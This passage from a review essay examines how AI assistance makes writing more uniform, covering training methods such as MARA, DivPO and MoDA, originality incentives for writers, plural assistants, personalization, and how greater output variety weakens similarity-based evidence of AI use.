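The best argument for standardization is that it can help people who write in a second language get published. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, each with a different idea, and rejects 40 of them for poor English. If AI editing fixes the language and the journal accepts them all, its style becomes more uniform, but its readers get 40 more ideas. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that a standard language can reduce bias against nonstandard dialects. A measure of similarity between published papers would capture only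 the loss of stylistic variety, because it would leave out the people the journal used to reject.

There is little direct evidence for this benefit. The Indian participants finished each text 35% faster with AI, and the Americans 30% faster, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether readers took the writers more seriously. Nearly all the Indians already spoke English, so people who struggle with the language might gain more. Correcting grammar can help readers understand a writer, but the essays on Diwali suggest that the argument is weaker when AI proposes the next ten words, because its suggestions can change what the writer says.

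### Can a small effect matter?

In the meta-analysis of assisted writing, AI made people's work more alike by only about a third of a standard deviation. A culture could probably tolerate a change this size in its average text.

Convergence could affect unusual texts much more than average ones. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve and AI rewriting cuts its variance by 21%, the low end of the range for rewritten stories and abstracts. The share of texts more than three of the original standard deviations from the average would then drop from 0.27% to 0.07%, a loss of nearly three quarters of the outliers. A loss this large would require everyone to use AI in the same way, and writers at the extremes may be the least likely to use it.

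How much that loss matters depends on the outliers. Some are confused or badly written, and readers would be glad to see them improved. Others may be the start of a new style, and none of these measures can distinguish between the two kinds.

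## Can variety be restored, and who has a reason to restore it?

In experiments, changes to training, to products and to writers' incentives have all made AI-assisted text more varied. But the gains are often smaller than the headline figures, and the people best able to make these changes often have little reason to.

### Raising the reward for rarer good answers

Equal rewards preserve the reference model's imbalance between good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues propose correcting this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. From the sampled answers that reach it, the method picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model, z. Each good answer y then earns

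r(z) + β × (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. In the formula for the optimal model, the new reward cancels the reference probability of every good answer:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(z)/β) × π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) = π_ref(z) × exp(r(z)/β)

The result no longer depends on y, so all good answers become equally probable. Suppose the reference model gives the river a probability of 98% and the thief 2%, both earn a reward of 1, and β is 0.05. MARA raises the thief's reward to 1 + 0.05 × ln(49), or about 1.19, which turns odds of 49 to 1 into even odds.

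GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on the request for a 1 or a 2. Ordinary training had nearly always produced a model that gave only one of the numbers, but many of the models trained with MARA gave both almost equally often. The results on ordinary chat requests were less clear.

| Training | Quality score from a separate reward model | Variety of wording | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
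|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

GX-Chen and colleagues say on their project page that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. That is true of wording, but semantic diversity was no higher than with GRPO and stayed below its starting level. The rise from 3.96 to 4.62 kinds of answer is less than twice its standard error, if the two estimates are independent. One likely reason for the low semantic diversity is that the formula equalises texts rather than ideas. It counts two wordings of the river metaphor as two answers, so an idea that people can word in many ways can still dominate.

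A test on models that design drug molecules had a similar outcome. With MARA, the models produced about 4% more unique high-scoring molecules at the lower of two quality thresholds and 11% to 12% more at the higher one, but the molecules' structures were about as varied as before.

### Rewarding difference directly

Other methods measure how unusual an answer is and reward that. DivPO, introduced in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), changes the pairs used in DPO so that the preferred answer is a rare one among the good answers and the rejected answer is a common one among the poor answers. The paper reports gains in quality and diversity on several creative tasks. Darling, from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), rewards quality and diversity together during reinforcement learning. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful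 Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes a simpler idea: let raters' data record ties, so that training need not pick a winner between two equally good answers.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports larger gains with a method called MoDA. During training, the model answers each request under six labels, such as "You are role 3". The diversity reward for an answer depends on how far its embedding is from the nearest of the other five. An answer earns this reward only if it meets a quality threshold based on the original model's answers to the same request. Without the threshold, the model could earn the reward by writing something irrelevant.

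When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. On open-ended tasks, its semantic diversity was 0.48, compared with 0.27 for the best DivPO model, and it also did better on tests of general ability. The count of shades is more convincing than the diversity score, because training directly rewarded embedding distance.

If the request contains no role label, the model returns to its standard behaviour. This is useful for factual questions, but it means that whoever designs the chatbot decides how much variety users get. A product would gain no variety if it never assigned roles, and little if it gave every user role 1.

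### More varied examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often removes more variety than preference tuning, so better examples might prevent much of the loss. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that adding ordinary SFT examples made a model's stories less varied, but Skobelev and colleagues found that more examples brought models closer to human variety. The results are compatible because in both cases more data made the model resemble its source more closely. Skobelev's examples came from many different people, while ordinary SFT data cover a narrower range than pretraining data.

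Springer and colleagues propose preserving the range of subjects a model learns in pretraining by labeling the pretraining documents with details such as topic and type of action. SFT then teaches the model how to answer given a label, without changing how it chooses labels. When the finished model receives a request, it first draws a label and then writes an answer that fits it. With this method, the loss of variety was up to six times smaller than with ordinary SFT. The labels must be present in pretraining, so a developer can't simply add them to an existing model.

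Other projects change the training data. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) uses instruction data produced by several models working together. People rated the resulting outputs more creative than an ordinary assistant's in 70.3% of comparisons. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) proposes further pretraining on varied creative writing.

Training on human examples may not fully restore variety. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on about half of a collection of 1,477 maths problems and 3,021 teacher comments on essays. After this supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the outputs' average semantic similarity fell by about a fifth, but it was still 30% higher than that of the human material. Calculation and construction tasks made up 96% of the models' maths problems, the same share as before training. Only 75% of the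 SFT models' comments on essays were accurate and relevant, and many relied on stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?"

More data might have helped these models, because they had fewer examples than the roughly 3,000 after which Skobelev's survey models settled near the human level, and their task was much harder than choosing a survey answer. But about half of the human-written maths problems, which came from a published curriculum, were also calculation problems, so even a model that copied the human mix perfectly would have favoured calculation.

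### Matching people or maximizing variety

A model can also be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues compare the chance that two of a model's answers match with the chance that two people's answers do:

collision ratio = model's match rate / people's match rate

A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people do. On programming problems, where the team measured similarity of program structure instead of exact matches, the four models started between 0.74 and 1.64. Both Qwen models were below 1, meaning they were more varied than human programmers, and both of Google's Gemma models were above 1. Fine-tuning on people's programs moved all four towards 1.

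With about 3,000 examples or more, all 12 combinations of model and survey had a median ratio within 10% of 1, the human level. Smaller sets could make the match worse. One survey model started close to the human level, but a small set of examples pushed its ratio as high as 2.22 before more data brought it back down.

Matching people's variety is a different goal from maximizing it. Suppose 60% of people compare time to a river and 40% to a thief, so two people match 52% of the time. If a model chooses the river 95% of the time, two of its answers match 90.5% of the time, which is 1.74 times the rate for people. MARA's target would be an even split, which lowers the ratio to 0.96 and makes the thief more common than it is among people. The difference grows with many possible answers, because a comparison that one person in a thousand would choose gets as large a share as the river.

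An even spread suits someone searching for new drug molecules or story ideas, but a researcher who uses a model to simulate survey respondents needs the human proportions. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee those proportions, because a model that chose the thief 60% of the time and the river 40% would also score 1.

### Rewarding writers for originality

Most experiments on assisted writing gave people little reason to stand out. Jo and Raghavan (2026, *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI*) tested whether such a reason would increase variety in a preregistered trial with 200 people. Each participant had up to five minutes to plan a story without AI, then about 20 minutes to write 250 to 350 words. Half wrote alone, and the other half had to use a chatbot running GPT-5-mini at least once.

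Within each half, the researchers promised some writers a bonus for originality and described the task as a competition with thousands of entries. They promised the others a bonus for organisation and technique and described the task as a class assignment.

Among writers offered a bonus for originality, the chatbot's first full drafts had an average similarity of 0.39. The finished stories scored 0.26, compared with 0.22 for writers offered the same bonus but working without AI, so the writers removed about three quarters of the extra similarity. Access to AI raised similarity by 0.043 with the originality bonus and by 0.062 with the quality bonus. The bonus made no clear difference to similarity among people writing without AI.

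The evidence for an effect of the incentive is weaker than the evidence for an effect of editing. Of seven embedding measures, three showed a difference between the two AI groups at the 5% level, and two showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. The groups were also given different scenarios as well as different bonuses, so the mention of a competition may have mattered as much as the money.

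Writers in the originality group copied less from the chatbot, though they spent up to 50% more time prompting it. Those who copied little wrote stories about as varied as stories written without the chatbot. But people chose how much to copy, and those who copied little may have been more distinctive writers anyway. Jo and Raghavan did not measure the quality of the stories, so the trial can't show whether originality reduced it.

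### One assistant or two

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues changed the product instead in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026). People wrote a short argumentative essay and a short creative one, with about five minutes for each. One group had no AI, another had either Claude or ChatGPT as a general assistant, and a third had both, in different roles. For the argumentative essay, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. For the creative essay, one focused on imagination and the other on structure. All the assistants gave brief feedback and did not write the essays.

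| Assistance | Similarity of ideas | Gain in quality (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | – |
| One generalist | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Two specialists | 0.737 | 0.23 |

Ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than with none (p = 0.033), though the effect was only 0.013. With two assistants, they were almost exactly as varied as without AI. Kumar and colleagues conclude that two assistants preserved more diversity than one, but the direct comparison between those two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.065).

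Only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable essays, which could have distorted the comparison if different kinds of people dropped out of each group. The design also can't separate the effect of a second model from that of the specialist roles. People with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused more often than people with one, and found the help less useful.

### Who gains and who bears the cost

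A writer who accepts a chatbot's suggestion gets a better text, but the whole group loses variety. In the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, writers conform more than is best for the group, and the excess grows as others place more value on the contrast between styles. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a similar dilemma over time, in which each person gains by delegating work to AI but widespread use degrades later models. The paper's pessimistic conclusion depends on severe model collapse, which developers can limit by continuing to train on human text.

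Competition could push towards variety. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that markets can favour varied AI models, because producers gain from being different. If ten writers use the same idea, worth $10,000 in total, and share the money equally, each gets $1,000. A writer who is alone in using a different idea worth $6,000 gets the full $6,000. A model that scores highest on a benchmark by giving the best single answer may therefore be a poor choice in a crowded market.

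Competition encourages variety only if someone notices the repetition and rewards work that differs. College applicants compete hard, yet the ideas in their essays converged after ChatGPT's release, and raters judged the newer essays more creative. A teacher who reads the whole class's work can more easily notice the repetition, and Jo and Raghavan suggest marking schemes that reward originality and personal voice.

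Developers have a similar problem. Raters usually compare answers to one request at a time, so a model's ratings don't drop if it gives a million people the same good answer. If users prefer a single assistant to a more varied pair, as Kumar's participants did, the single assistant will also get higher satisfaction scores.

Developers could try to increase variety without retraining their models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a provider can reword requests or add hidden instructions inside the product, without any effort from users. This would be cheap, but rewording has not clearly increased the number of ideas.

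### Personalization

A personalized assistant could give a company a commercial reason to preserve differences between people, since users may like a tool that writes in their own style. The evidence that personalization helps is mixed. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), campaigns that AI produced alone had an average creativity score of 31.8. Campaigns by people working with a generic assistant averaged 53.7, and those by people with a personalized one averaged 52.3. Personalization therefore did not raise the average, though the study found signs of a benefit among the highest-quality campaigns.

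Personalization can also preserve one kind of variety while losing another. An assistant trained on Ana's old essays may keep her writing distinct from Ben's while making her next essay more like her last. If personalization changes only style, both may still receive the same argument in different wording.

### Variety weakens the evidence of AI use

Making AI texts more varied also makes similarity weaker evidence that people used AI. When two people give the same answer, the likelihood ratio for "both used this model" against "neither used AI" is the collision ratio, which is the model's match rate divided by people's match rate. Fine-tuning that brings this ratio down to 1 makes the model as varied as people, and a match between two answers is then no evidence about whether AI wrote them.

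Particular answers could still suggest AI use if the model gives them more often than people do, as in the example with the river and thief shares reversed. A model that matched the human proportions exactly would remove that clue too.

Incentives for originality have a similar effect. In Jo and Raghavan's trial, the chatbot's first drafts shared noticeably more wording than unaided stories did, but the finished stories did not. The finished stories were still slightly more alike in meaning and style, but the difference was far too small to identify any one writer as having used the chatbot.

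A reference pool also becomes less useful. If greater variety cuts an answer's share of outputs from 1% to 0.1%, its chance of appearing in a pool of 200 texts falls from 87% to 18%. Personalization makes the pool even less useful, because the examiner can't recreate a student's history with the chatbot.

An error in the match rate for unaided students also distorts estimates of how many students in a class used AI. Suppose 20% of students use AI, and the match rate is 2% for them and 1% for everyone else, so 1.2% of all students match. An examiner who believes the rate for unaided students is 0.5% will estimate that 47% used AI.

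A company's archive of answers is an exception. It contains the text each user received, and the more varied those texts are, the less likely an unaided writer is to match one by chance. Detectors that look for general signs of machine writing could also keep working if models' answers vary in their ideas but keep a recognisable style.

Some newer models are already less repetitive than their predecessors, as with the two DeepSeek models in Parikh's census. An examiner who set a matching threshold using the older DeepSeek model could therefore miss many users of the newer one.
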